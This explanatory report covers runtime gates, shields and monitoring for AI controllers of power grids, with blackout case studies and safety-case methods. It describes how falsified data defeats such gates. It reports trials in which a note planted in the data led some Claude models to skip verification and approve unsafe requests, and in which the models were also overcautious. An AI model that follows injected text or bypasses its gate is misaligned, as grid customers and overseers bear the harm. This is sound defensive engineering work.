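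*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose a fast program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, while verified software stops it from adding, deleting or changing any. When the fast program finishes, the system checks that the items are in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or the program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

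Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes judging the state the command leads to. The system can safely carry out a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still keep the equipment stable afterwards. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, and its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the second one can handle.

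A shield does a similar job for an AI that learns by trial and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the AI a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the AI chooses. The computation treats control as a game against the surroundings and rules out every state from which they could force a violation of the rule, so a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The method works only if the simplified model allows for everything the real surroundings can do.

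Researchers now often place a simulation between an AI agent and the grid. It tries each proposed command on a computer model of the network and releases the command only if the predicted state is within limits. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a related system for a transmission control room. The language model chooses which tools to run and explains the results, conventional software does every calculation, and a person approves any action that would change something. The numbers on the operator's screen come directly from the calculations, not from the language model's text.

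### What the gate's guarantee depends on

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves such a guarantee for a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. A neural network controls the voltage of a solar installation, which has to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts, and a conventional controller serves as the backup. The proof relies on recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module calculates whether the neural network's next command could lead to an unsafe or unrecoverable state, and if so, it switches to the backup. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the neural network does.

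That conclusion holds only if several other assumptions are true. The table shows how each could be false in the three-line region.

| The guarantee needs | How it could fail in the region |
|---|---|
| Control of every route to the equipment | A maintenance login lets the AI send commands straight to the generators |
| True measurements | The state estimate shows 150 MW of imports when the real figure is 180 MW |
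| A correct model | The gate assumes that a line can carry 100 MW, but it can carry only 80 MW |
| A working backup | The backup controller runs on the same server as the AI and stops with it |
| Time to switch | The backup takes over, but the generators need five minutes to respond |

To illustrate the last row, suppose demand is rising by 1 MW a minute, the backup takes five minutes to have any effect, and imports have reached 198 MW. The region can still withstand the loss of a line, but imports will reach 203 MW before the backup takes effect. The recoverable states end at 195 MW, so a gate that hands over at 200 MW acts too late. If the state estimate can also be 5 MW too low, the gate has to hand over at 190 MW.

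Damare and colleagues measured their margin by replacing the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch came about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit. They also compared the equations behind the proof with a detailed simulator, and the voltages differed by at most 0.21 percent. However, the equations and the simulator are both models, and the team did not test a physical microgrid.

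The backup normally needs a safety proof too, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft whose neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The guarantee then depends more on the checks, which have to establish safety in real time rather than in advance.

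A gate that has to repeat an N-1 analysis for every command also has little time. It can save time by screening the contingencies with a quick approximation and running the full power flow only for those that look dangerous. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested this method on three public grid models. Based on past data, at most 15 percent of the skipped contingencies were expected to overload a line. On two of the three grids, the actual share reached 50 to 86 percent under heavier stress. The approximation had labelled many dangerous contingencies as safe, and no threshold could correct that.

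Manoharan's remedy runs the full calculation on a fresh random sample of contingencies for each decision and uses the results to set how many others the gate may skip. This kept the share of dangerous contingencies among those skipped within its limit and avoided between 29 and 75 percent of the full calculations. But the method allows a small share of the skipped contingencies to be dangerous, whereas N-1 allows none. It also assumes the full grid model is accurate and checks only for overloads, so it would have missed the high voltages in North Macedonia.

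### What a proof about a neural network covers

If the AI is a small neural network, engineers can also try to verify the network itself. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced a framework for doing this in power systems. The paper applies it to networks that classify grid conditions as safe or unsafe, to find the range of inputs that receive each label and the small input changes that produce a wrong label.

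Such a proof shows that if the input is within a stated range, the output stays within stated limits. Suppose a neural network sets a region's local generation to 60 MW, plus one megawatt for every megawatt of demand above 200 MW. Demand can be anything from 150 to 260 MW. Subtracting the lowest generation from the highest demand gives a quick upper bound on imports of 260 − 60 = 200 MW. This bound is correct but pessimistic, because the two never occur together. Splitting the demand range at 200 MW gives the exact maximum. Below the split, imports are at most 200 − 60 = 140 MW. Above it, generation rises as fast as demand, so imports stay at 140 MW. Verification software makes similar splits across hundreds of artificial neurons and may run out of time before it reaches the exact answer.

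The proof in this example covers neither a demand of 270 MW, which is outside the stated range, nor the loss of a line. With one line out, imports would have to fall to 100 MW for the region to withstand another loss, but the neural network would still import up to 140 MW. And if a faulty meter reports a demand of 200 MW when the real figure is 260 MW, the network's output is correct for the reported demand, but real imports are 200 MW.

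Ordinary tests can miss the worst cases within the range a guarantee covers. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) found that the provable worst case could be about ten times as bad as the worst case in sampled tests. The provable worst case tended to lie at the edge of the training range, so training on a wider range than the guarantee covers improved the guaranteed results.

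*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Its neural networks predict the cheapest dispatch that respects the grid's limits, and the proofs cover every combination of loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal. On the largest grid, a network with ordinary training exceeded the voltage limits by at most one percent of nominal voltage in 5,000 tests, but the verifier could not rule out a violation of 53 times nominal, a number that mainly reflects how loose the bound was. Training the network to shrink the bound reduced it to 35 percent of nominal, still far too much for a grid that typically allows five percent either way. With the same training, the verifier ruled out all line overloads on the smallest grid.

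Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to predicted voltages. The neural network that allowed a full voltage check did not always match actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the loads implied by its predictions differed from the real ones by about 15 percent on average at individual buses. A second design used a conventional power-flow calculation for the voltages and always matched demand, but the verifier could then check only the generator settings.

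These neural networks have at most a few hundred neurons, while language models have billions of parameters, so a company that uses a language model as its controller still has to rely on a gate.

### A gate tested against its own model

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, proved a guarantee for a simulation gate and measured what happens when one of the guarantee's assumptions is false. The gate releases a command only if the command is correctly formed and the simulation predicts that the grid will remain connected, every line and generator will stay within its limits, and cuts to customers' power will not exceed a set amount. The guarantee assumes that every command passes through the gate, that the equipment obeys only released commands, and that the simulation predicts the relevant results exactly.

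Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-bus grid. In 500 trials, a program standing in for a compromised AI proposed 421 unsafe commands. All 421 passed a format check, and 210 passed a filter for suspicious text. TwinGridShield released none of them. But Rafy used the same simulation to decide which commands were unsafe, and acknowledges that the result only confirms that the software follows its own rule.

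In the more useful test, the real grid differed from the model. When the load at each bus could differ from its measured value by up to 20 percent, the gate released 5.6 percent of the unsafe commands. When the real line ratings were 5, 10 and 20 percent below those in the model, it released 10, 17 and 30 percent of them. The load errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, but the rating errors all made the model overstate how much power the lines could carry.

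The same rating error would be serious in the three-line region. If lines rated at 100 MW can carry only 80 MW, the region can import at most 160 MW and still withstand the loss of one line. A gate using the wrong ratings would allow imports of 200 MW.

TwinGridShield also checks only the state immediately after a command and does not simulate the loss of another line. Such a gate would therefore let the AI lower the region's local generation from 80 to 40 MW, which overloads no line but leaves the region unable to meet N-1. The prototype does not check voltage either.

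### When the AI and the gate use the same false data

A gate that shares its data with the AI may approve an unsafe command for the same reason the AI proposed it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested how often this happens on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations totalling 8.13 MW. Groups of installations that had been holding back their output sent requests to export more. Exporting more raises the local voltage, which had to stay within 5 percent of nominal.

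Xia kept the simulation of the real network separate from the operator's model, so that the operator could be wrong. All 1,654 requests were difficult. The safe ones would raise the highest voltage to between 4 and 4.95 percent above nominal, and the unsafe ones to between 5.05 and 6.5 percent.

The ordinary gate estimated the state of the network, tested the measurements for inconsistencies and simulated each request. With honest data, it approved 3 percent of the unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of the safe ones. Xia then let an attacker falsify the data that the solar installations report, making the voltage look lower than it was. The false values passed the inconsistency tests because they were consistent with each other and few other measurements covered the same points. The ordinary gate then approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests.

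Xia's alternative gate also uses smart meters, which send their readings through a channel the attacker does not control. It selects the four metered points where the request should raise the voltage most. At each point, it adds the predicted rise to the meter reading and rejects the request if the total exceeds the limit. If all four points pass, the system carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual rise with the prediction. This gate approved 3.1 percent of the unsafe requests but rejected 22 percent of the safe ones.

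The table compares the two gates with some cheaper remedies.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests rejected, with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar installations for their data again | 94% | 3% |
| Rejects if smart meters and estimate disagree | 58% | 4% |
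| Adds the predicted rise to smart-meter readings, then runs a trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Wider margins worked poorly because an attacker who knows the margin can adjust the false data to fit it. Querying the solar installations again returned the same false values. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate helped somewhat. But the meters have errors of their own, so the gate has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can succeed with a small difference in the right place.

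Xia also tried adding the four meter readings to the state estimate. With both gates tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, this approach approved 32 percent of the unsafe ones, compared with 8 percent for the direct check. The four true readings were only a few of the many measurements in the estimate, and they typically removed only about a sixth of the false shift in voltage. Giving less weight to all data from solar installations cut the 32 percent to 10, but the operator then has to know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the installations making the request, the rest of the data was untampered, and the reweighted estimate approved fewer unsafe requests than the direct check.

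With the direct check, increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19 to 0.2 percent. It also raised the share of safe requests the gate rejected from 11 to 37 percent, because each additional meter is another chance for a small measurement error to push a reading over the limit.

These percentages apply to one simulated network and one kind of decision, and Xia chose requests close to the limit. The direct check would reject far fewer safe requests farther from the limit. Even in this experiment, the meter check alone rejected 56 percent of the safe requests within 0.25 percent of the limit but only 1 percent of those at least 0.75 percent away. Reading smart meters on demand also takes minutes, so the method suits a gradual release of solar power better than an emergency like the one in Spain.

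### Wrong records and attacks on the new gate

Errors in the operator's records were harder to catch than false measurements. Local networks deliver power on three conductors, called phases, and records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. In such cases the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of the unsafe requests, and the new gate approved 12 percent. The smart meters helped less here because the gate used the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter was on. With the meter check alone, the gate approved 28 percent, and adding the trial step reduced this to 12 percent.

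Whether a source counts as independent therefore depends on the fault. Querying the solar installations again was useless when an attacker controlled their data. When only the phase records were wrong, the installations still gave correct readings, and adding the predicted rise to those worked almost as well as adding it to the smart-meter readings, with 29 percent of unsafe requests approved compared with 28 percent.

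A trial step can reveal a wrong prediction only if a small change is enough to expose the error. It would probably not have revealed the relay settings that mattered in Spain, because a relay does nothing until the voltage reaches its threshold.

Xia next let the attacker tailor the false data to each gate. The new gate approved 87 percent of 143 new unsafe requests. It took the current voltage from the smart meters, but it still used data from the solar installations to predict how far the voltage would rise. Xia changed the gate to calculate the rise from the export limits the operator had set, and it then approved 20 percent. A gate that added the meter readings to the state estimate approved 78 percent even after the same change.

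Most of the remaining approvals led to small violations. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 percent of nominal, the attacker got fewer than 2 percent past the revised gate. But the attacker chose from a fixed set of strategies, so a more inventive one might exceed the 20 percent.

### Trials with Claude models

An AI that can read the independent meters itself might not need a gate. Xia tested this by giving three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, tools for estimating the network's state, simulating requests, reading smart meters and running trials. Without a gate, the models read the meters in at least 89 percent of runs. When data was falsified, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. A simple program that trusted the state estimate approved every unsafe request it received.

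The trade-off was excess caution. On safe requests with honest data, the models released 68 to 76 percent of the solar power requested, while the simple program behind the new gate released 96 percent.

Their checking was also easy to disrupt. When a note in the data said verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The note did not mislead Opus. Wrong phase records led to five more violations, four by Haiku and one by Sonnet. The new gate would have prevented seven of these eight violations. Adding the checking procedure to the models' instructions, instead of using the gate, gave no clear improvement. When phase records were wrong, the three models caused seven violations with the procedure and five without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

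In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. In half the runs, calling the gate was voluntary, and the system carried out whatever the model decided. In the other half, the system carried out only decisions the gate had approved. When calling it was voluntary, Haiku called the gate in 93 percent of runs and Sonnet in all of them.

Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations. In 164 runs with an unsafe request, Haiku's violations rose from 10 with a voluntary check to 12 with a mandatory one, and Sonnet's rose from 11 to 14. Chance could explain both increases. The check had wrongly approved nearly all of the requests that led to violations, so forcing the models to consult it could not help.

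But that is a weak argument for leaving the check voluntary. Xia also ran a program that never called the gate. It caused 72 violations with the voluntary check and none with the mandatory one, which blocked all its requests, including the safe ones. A company that assumes its AI may issue any command has to plan for an AI that behaves like this program. For the Claude models, the mandatory check reduced the safe power released by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The trials also covered only one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to how the models checked.

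### How much agreement between the AI and the gate is worth

Agreement between an AI and its gate is evidence of safety only to the extent that the two rely on independent information. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the AI's proposals is unsafe because the state estimate is wrong. A gate that uses the same estimate will approve nearly all of those proposals, so about one in 1,000 approved commands will be unsafe. If the gate instead has its own measurements and catches 97 percent of the unsafe proposals, about 3 in 100,000 approved commands will be unsafe. The AI and the gate agree on almost every command in both cases, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the gate is working.

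Nuclear regulators have long applied a similar principle to conventional software. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) reports that Canada requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and that other countries have similar rules. The paper's main argument for separation is that it keeps the safety system simple enough to get right. Separation also makes a single fault less likely to disable both systems.

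For the three-line region, the company could connect a separate sensor on each line directly to the gate. Suppose the state estimate shows 150 MW of imports, but the real figure is 180 MW, and the AI asks to lower local generation by 40 MW. Using the estimate, the gate would predict imports of 190 MW and approve the command. With its own sensor readings, it would predict 220 MW and reject it. As in Xia's experiment, the gate should use these readings directly in its safety check instead of feeding them into the shared estimate. It should also calculate the command's effect from the generators' settings, not from the AI's description.

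Even with sensors on the lines, the gate is not fully independent of the AI, because it still needs line ratings and relay settings, and both may come from the same database that the AI uses. The company can have someone check the most important entries against the equipment. The fault model should treat an error in anything the AI and the gate still share as a single fault that makes both wrong at once.

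## Providing for faults beyond the assumptions

No fault model covers every fault. Two of the region's lines may fail together, or an error in a shared database may give both the AI and the gate wrong data. A company can prepare for such cases by giving several guarantees instead of one, each covering more faults than the last but promising less. It can guarantee that nobody loses supply under ordinary faults, and that the loss stays below a stated limit under severe ones. For faults beyond those, it promises only that the region can restart after a shutdown.

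### Three guarantees for the three-line region

| Tier | Faults covered | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One line at a time, with time to readjust, or any command within the AI's authority | No customer loses supply |
| 2 | Two lines at once, or a second line before the region has readjusted | At most 100 MW of demand loses supply, for at most half an hour |
| 3 | Everything else, as long as relays protect the equipment and the region still has either a line to the national grid or a generator that can start without outside power | The region may go dark, but its equipment survives and everyone has power again within 24 hours |

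Tier 2 disconnects 100 MW of demand. This is always enough, because the existing 60 MW floor on local generation keeps imports at or below 200 MW and a single line can carry 100 MW. At 4 MW a minute, local generators need 25 minutes to replace that power, provided the company keeps enough of them in reserve. If one line failure in a hundred also involves a second line, the region will need tier 2 about once in 33 years.

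Even tier 3 has a fault assumption. If a relay fails to act and a large transformer burns out, the region may wait months for a new one.

### The five states of a European grid

European operators already use a similar scale. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, the guideline that defines N-1, also distinguishes five states. The table simplifies the definitions and applies them to the winter evening.

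| State | Definition | In the three-line region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The grid is within its limits and would remain so after any listed loss, once remedial actions have taken effect | Three lines carry 60 MW each |
| Alert | The grid is within its limits, but a listed loss would break one | Two lines carry 90 MW each |
| Emergency | The grid has broken a limit, a defence measure has operated, or essential control-room tools have been unavailable for over 30 minutes | One line carries 180 MW, or automatic equipment has disconnected 80 MW of demand |
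| Blackout | More than half of demand has lost supply, or there has been no voltage for at least three minutes | All three lines are out |
| Restoration | The operator has begun to carry out its restoration plan | Staff restart the generators |

These thresholds suit national grids run by people. Under them, an AI controller could be out of action for 29 minutes without putting the grid in an emergency state, although the region should recover from the loss of a line within 20 minutes. The company therefore needs shorter time limits of its own.

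### Shedding load before and after a split

Load shedding is the automatic disconnection of customers to reduce demand to what the grid can supply. A second regulation, which the European Commission (2017) adopted for emergencies and restoration, sets the minimum for load shedding. In continental Europe, relays must disconnect 5 percent of national demand when the frequency falls to 49 hertz and a total of 45 percent by 48 hertz, in at least six steps. The relays measure frequency locally, so they don't need a control room or an AI.

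Shedding 45 percent of demand would not be enough if the region lost all three lines on the winter evening. Demand would fall from 260 MW to 143 MW, but local generators supply only 80 MW.

Part of the Czech grid collapsed in much the same way on 4 July 2025. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) reports that a conductor broke on a 400-kilovolt line at 11:51, when the grid met N-1. Within a minute the area had also lost several hundred megawatts of generation. The load on another line, V208, rose to 143 percent of its limit, and at 11:59:44 a dispatcher switched the line off to prevent permanent damage. The area's last two connections to the rest of the grid tripped about three seconds later, leaving it 1,800 MW short. Load shedding removed 766 MW, but the frequency fell past all six thresholds in 0.3 seconds, and the area lost power less than a second after it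 separated. About 2,300 MW of demand lost supply and around one million customers were affected, according to oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* (2026).

According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), load shedding failed because the imbalance was too large. Shedding even 45 percent of the area's demand would have removed only about 1,035 MW.

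The frequency stayed normal for the eight minutes before the split because the area was still connected to the rest of Europe, so the frequency relays did nothing while V208 overheated. A scheme triggered by the overload could have acted much earlier. Bringing V208 back to its limit required cutting its power flow by about 30 percent. If that flow fell in proportion to the area's imports, disconnecting roughly 400 to 550 MW of demand would have been enough.

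In Tier 2, a sensor on the region's last line should detect an overload, and local equipment should then disconnect enough customers to bring the flow down to 100 MW. The equipment has to finish before the line's own relay acts. One of the Czech relays waited three seconds, which would be enough time for automatic equipment to respond but not for a person.

### Islands, plant trips and restarting

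An operator can also split a grid deliberately to save part of it. The region could open its last line and disconnect 180 MW of demand at the same time, leaving 80 MW of local generation to supply the remaining 80 MW of demand. The local generators would then have to hold the frequency themselves. The Czech operator, ČEPS, pays some power stations to maintain this ability and requires them to keep an island, a section cut off from the rest of the grid, stable for at least two hours.

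A small island has little room for error, since a 10 MW mistake would equal an eighth of the region's generation. EPRI reports that the industry now prefers to keep grids connected so they can share resources. It describes deliberately isolating an area with high voltage as a very risky strategy. The region should therefore stay connected through its last line as long as that line can carry the flow.

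Power stations and factories have trip systems that shut equipment down before it is damaged, but a state that is safe for the plant can harm the grid. At the Czech power station Ledvice, a valve stuck, steam became too hot and the boiler shut down 38 seconds after the first power line tripped. This took 292 MW from an area that was already short of power. During the final collapse, three units at other stations disconnected from the grid but kept running to supply their own pumps and controls, and dispatchers reconnected them within two hours.

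A power station that has shut down completely usually needs outside power to start again. Black start means starting a station without outside power, often with a diesel generator or water turbine, and then reconnecting lines and customers in small steps. The Czech dispatchers could instead draw power from the working grid around the affected area, and all customers had power again by 17:35.

Spain needed both methods in April 2025. Power Magazine reports that black-start attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some units were difficult to start, telephone systems at generators and local network companies failed, and solar and wind plants that nobody could control made the small islands unstable. EU rules already required 24 hours of backup power for the telephones and a test of each black-start unit every three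 years, but testing units one at a time does not show that a whole region can restart.

The 24-hour deadline in tier 3 reflects the same rules. Essential substations also need to have only 24 hours of backup power, so the equipment a restart depends on may lose power if the restart takes longer.

### What the fallbacks assume

Load shedding by frequency works if the shortage is small enough, the frequency falls slowly enough and disconnecting a district reduces demand. Rooftop solar can make that last assumption false. Suppose a district uses 10 MW and its rooftop panels produce 7 MW. Disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting the district makes the shortage 2 MW worse. EPRI has found that load shedding has increasingly delivered less than expected in major events over the past five years. Some operators now display in the control room how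 much demand each step would actually remove.

A defence plan may also not cover the cause of the emergency. In Spain and Portugal, the plans targeted low frequency, but high voltage spread the collapse. EU rules call for automatic schemes against low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse. For voltage, operators can choose from a list that includes disconnecting customers when voltage is low, so they can comply without any automatic defence against high voltage.

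The region's backup controller could have the same gap. Suppose it takes over when the AI stops and raises local generation whenever imports are too high for the region to withstand the loss of a line. On a mild spring night with 30 MW of imports, it would do nothing while the voltage climbed. It needs another rule that switches on the reactors, and the company has to test that rule at low demand.

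### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

A fallback is more useful if it starts before anything fails, which requires signs that an assumption no longer holds. For the three-line region, the company could use the following signs.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Enough reactive power is in reserve | A generator absorbs less than instructed, or too few reactors remain available | The AI may not issue commands that raise the voltage |
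| The network model is current | Someone has switched equipment since the last N-1 calculation | The AI waits for a new result before its next switching action |
| Measurements are correct | The gate's line sensors and the state estimate differ by more than 5 MW | The gate uses the less favourable figure, and staff take over dispatch if the difference persists |
| Generators stay connected as modelled | One disconnects and nobody can explain why | The gate assumes that similar units will disconnect too, and staff investigate |
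| The AI has fresh data | The data behind a command is more than 12 seconds old | The AI stops and the backup controller takes over |

The gate or the equipment has to enforce these responses, because a company that assumes its AI may issue any command cannot also rely on the AI to restrict itself.

Control rooms already monitor some of these signs. According to EPRI, operators compare the reactive output of important generators with what they expect. Quick switching can change the network faster than the N-1 software can update, so checking whether anything has changed since the last run is a better test than checking how many minutes old the network model is.

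There should be a separate rule for unexplained trips. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout recommended a check whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly in normal operation. Such a check after the disconnections of 22 April 2025 might have exposed some of the relay settings that mattered in the blackout six days later.

Dai and colleagues propose escalating the response in stages. Crossing a threshold narrows what the AI may do, repeated crossings switch it to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action. They treat the thresholds as a compromise between missed problems, false alarms, delay and the staff's workload.

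Suppose the gate compares its sensors with the state estimate once a minute, and random errors cause a false alarm in one comparison out of 10,000, or about once a week. Requiring three alarms in a row almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but it delays a real alarm by two minutes, longer than the whole Iberian collapse. It also doesn't help with a badly calibrated sensor, which repeats the same error in every comparison. The company could let a single alarm narrow the AI's authority, which does little harm, and wait for three before calling staff.

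### How much time a person needs

Such plans usually end by handing control to staff, but cascades often leave no time for that. The three large losses of generation in Spain happened within 21 seconds. The Czech dispatchers had eight minutes and still could not work out what had happened.

The dispatchers saw that generation was missing but could not tell which plants had stopped. Ledvice's circuit breaker still showed as closed although the unit produced nothing, and many small plants sent no live data to the control room. The current on V208 was an estimated 1,035 amperes, but its sensors could not read above 900. The dispatchers found no workable way to reroute the power and judged that changing power stations' output would take too long. They asked Ledvice's owner about the plant at 11:58:25, more than six minutes after the boiler shut down and 79 seconds before they switched off V208.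 They declared an emergency on European operators' shared display only at about 12:08.

An AI would have received the same misleading signals, although it could have simulated more remedies in the time available. The final Czech report recommends better data and models, decision support for control rooms and more joint training.

Dispatchers who take over from an AI may be in a worse position, because they will not have been running the grid in the preceding hours. Direct evidence on how much skill they lose after years of automation is thin, since few grids have operated that way. EPRI describes a related problem, which is that experienced operators rely on intuitions from grids dominated by large spinning generators, and these are an incomplete guide to grids full of solar and wind plants. Many training simulators cannot reproduce the new behaviour, and some European operators train staff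 only on the job. It would be unwise to assume that dispatchers keep their skills through long disuse if those skills can become outdated even with daily use.

Staff who take over from a cost-cutting AI also need explicit permission to spend money on safety. EPRI reviewed recordings, supplied by the electricity company Endesa, in which Spanish operators discussed the shortage of voltage control in the south and cited the market's order of dispatch, which puts cheaper plants first, as an obstacle to securing more generation. Endesa has an interest in the dispute, but the problem could occur anywhere.

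Hand-over to staff can still work if the grid becomes safer while they prepare. Suppose the AI stops just after the region loses a line, when imports are 180 MW. If staff need eight minutes to understand the situation and the generators need another 20 to respond, the region is exposed for 28 minutes. If the backup controller starts raising generation at once, imports will have fallen to 148 MW by the time staff understand the situation. Losing two lines leaves only seconds to respond, so the company should not count on a person at all in tier 2.

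### Whether extra layers add more faults than they remove

Critics of added protection argue that every automatic layer can fail or act at the wrong time. In Spain, some relays disconnected plants at voltages they should have tolerated. In the Czech Republic, four generating units switched to the control mode meant for islands within seconds of the first line trip, more than eight and a half minutes before an island formed. As a result, one station probably lost 17 MW of output.

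The Czech relay that opened one of the last connections had a limit of 2,880 amperes. It started its three-second timer at 2,810 amperes, within the manufacturer's tolerance, and tripped at 2,780 because the current had not fallen below the 2,736 amperes needed to reset it. The assumption that it would not trip below 2,880 amperes would have been wrong, even though the relay worked to specification.

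The case for automation is that some emergencies can't be handled any other way. EPRI gives an example from Sweden in 2022, when a short circuit lasted seven seconds, far longer than normal. Automatic controls switched 35 reactors and capacitor banks in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse, and no customers lost supply. France has automated about half of its equipment of this kind, while Spain still switched its reactors by hand in April 2025.

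For tier 2, the company can compare the risk of a blackout without load shedding with the risk of false trips. Losing two lines, which happens once in 33 years, would black out 260 MW for perhaps five hours without load shedding, an average loss of 39 megawatt-hours a year. With load shedding, the same event would lose at most 50 megawatt-hours, an average of 1.5 a year. A false trip would also lose up to 50 megawatt-hours, so the scheme would have to trip falsely about three times every four years before it did more harm than good.

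That comparison treats each false trip as a separate local event. If 38 similar regions used the same software, one bad update could disconnect 3,800 MW of demand at once and push up frequency and voltage. The company can reduce this risk by building the scheme from simple relays and setting them separately for each region. It can also require two signals before the relays act, such as an overload on the last line and open breakers on the other two. The second signal makes false trips rarer, but the scheme will not operate if that signal is missing when two lines fail.

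## Writing the assumptions into the safety case and reviewing them

The three-tier guarantee for the region depends on assumptions about lines, relays, generators, sensors and software. Different people know about each of these, and some will have changed jobs by the time anyone needs the information. The safety case is the natural place to record the assumptions, but *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that existing safety cases often leave assumptions implicit. Engineers who change a system then have no reliable way to tell which parts of the argument the change affects.

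### Where an assumption sits in the argument

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Many authors diagram this structure in goal structuring notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements.

| Element | What it contains | Example for the three-line region |
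|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | No customer loses supply when any one line fails |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links smaller claims to a larger one | Consider each failure on the list in turn |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The latest power-flow study |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a claim | The dated list of failures |
| Assumption | A statement that the author leaves without support | The list contains every event that can disconnect a line |
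| Justification | The reason for choosing an approach | The grid code requires this kind of study |

Solid-headed arrows lead from each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to the context, assumptions and justifications. A reader who follows only the solid arrows from the top claim down to the evidence therefore never reaches an assumption, which the standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

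In the notation, an author can attach an assumption to a goal or a strategy, but not to a solution. A power-flow study is a solution, so the author cannot attach to it the assumption that it used the true relay settings. The author has to add a claim, such as "the study predicts each line's flow to within 5 MW", and attach the assumption to that claim.

Adelard, a British company that makes safety-case software, suggests using explicit assumptions to mark uncertainty or a claim that another party has to address. One such claim in the three-line region is that other companies' power plants obey the grid code. The diagram shows that somebody else has to support this claim, but not whether anyone has.

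### Testing assumptions with defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter method in which each step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Suppose the company shows that the region survives the loss of any one of its three lines. This does not prove the larger claim that the region survives any single fault, because a busbar fault could disconnect two lines. To close the gap, the writer of the safety case adds a side claim that the three line losses are the only single faults that can occur. That claim also needs evidence, and the search for it would reveal the possible busbar fault.

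A defeater is a stated reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. To illustrate them, suppose the company claims that a solar plant will stay connected when a short circuit makes the voltage dip.

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim is false: the plant disconnected during a dip last March.
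- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence: the owner signed the compliance certificate without testing the relay.
- An **undercutting** defeater is a gap in the reasoning: the plant passed a test with one dip, but a storm can cause six.

Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" more broadly, to include cases where the evidence is too weak. A defeater can also challenge an assumption directly, according to the GSN documentation from fortiss, a German research institute.

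To judge how strong a piece of evidence is, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One of the measures they discuss is

*(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))*

where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose 98 percent of the plants that would stay connected have a compliance certificate, but so do 90 percent of those that would not. The certificate then scores 0.08 / 1.88, or about 0.04. If an engineer reads the relay settings on site and finds acceptable ones at 95 percent of the good plants and 5 percent of the bad ones, an acceptable reading scores 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to invented probabilities, but the comparison shows why a folder full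 of certificates can be almost worthless.

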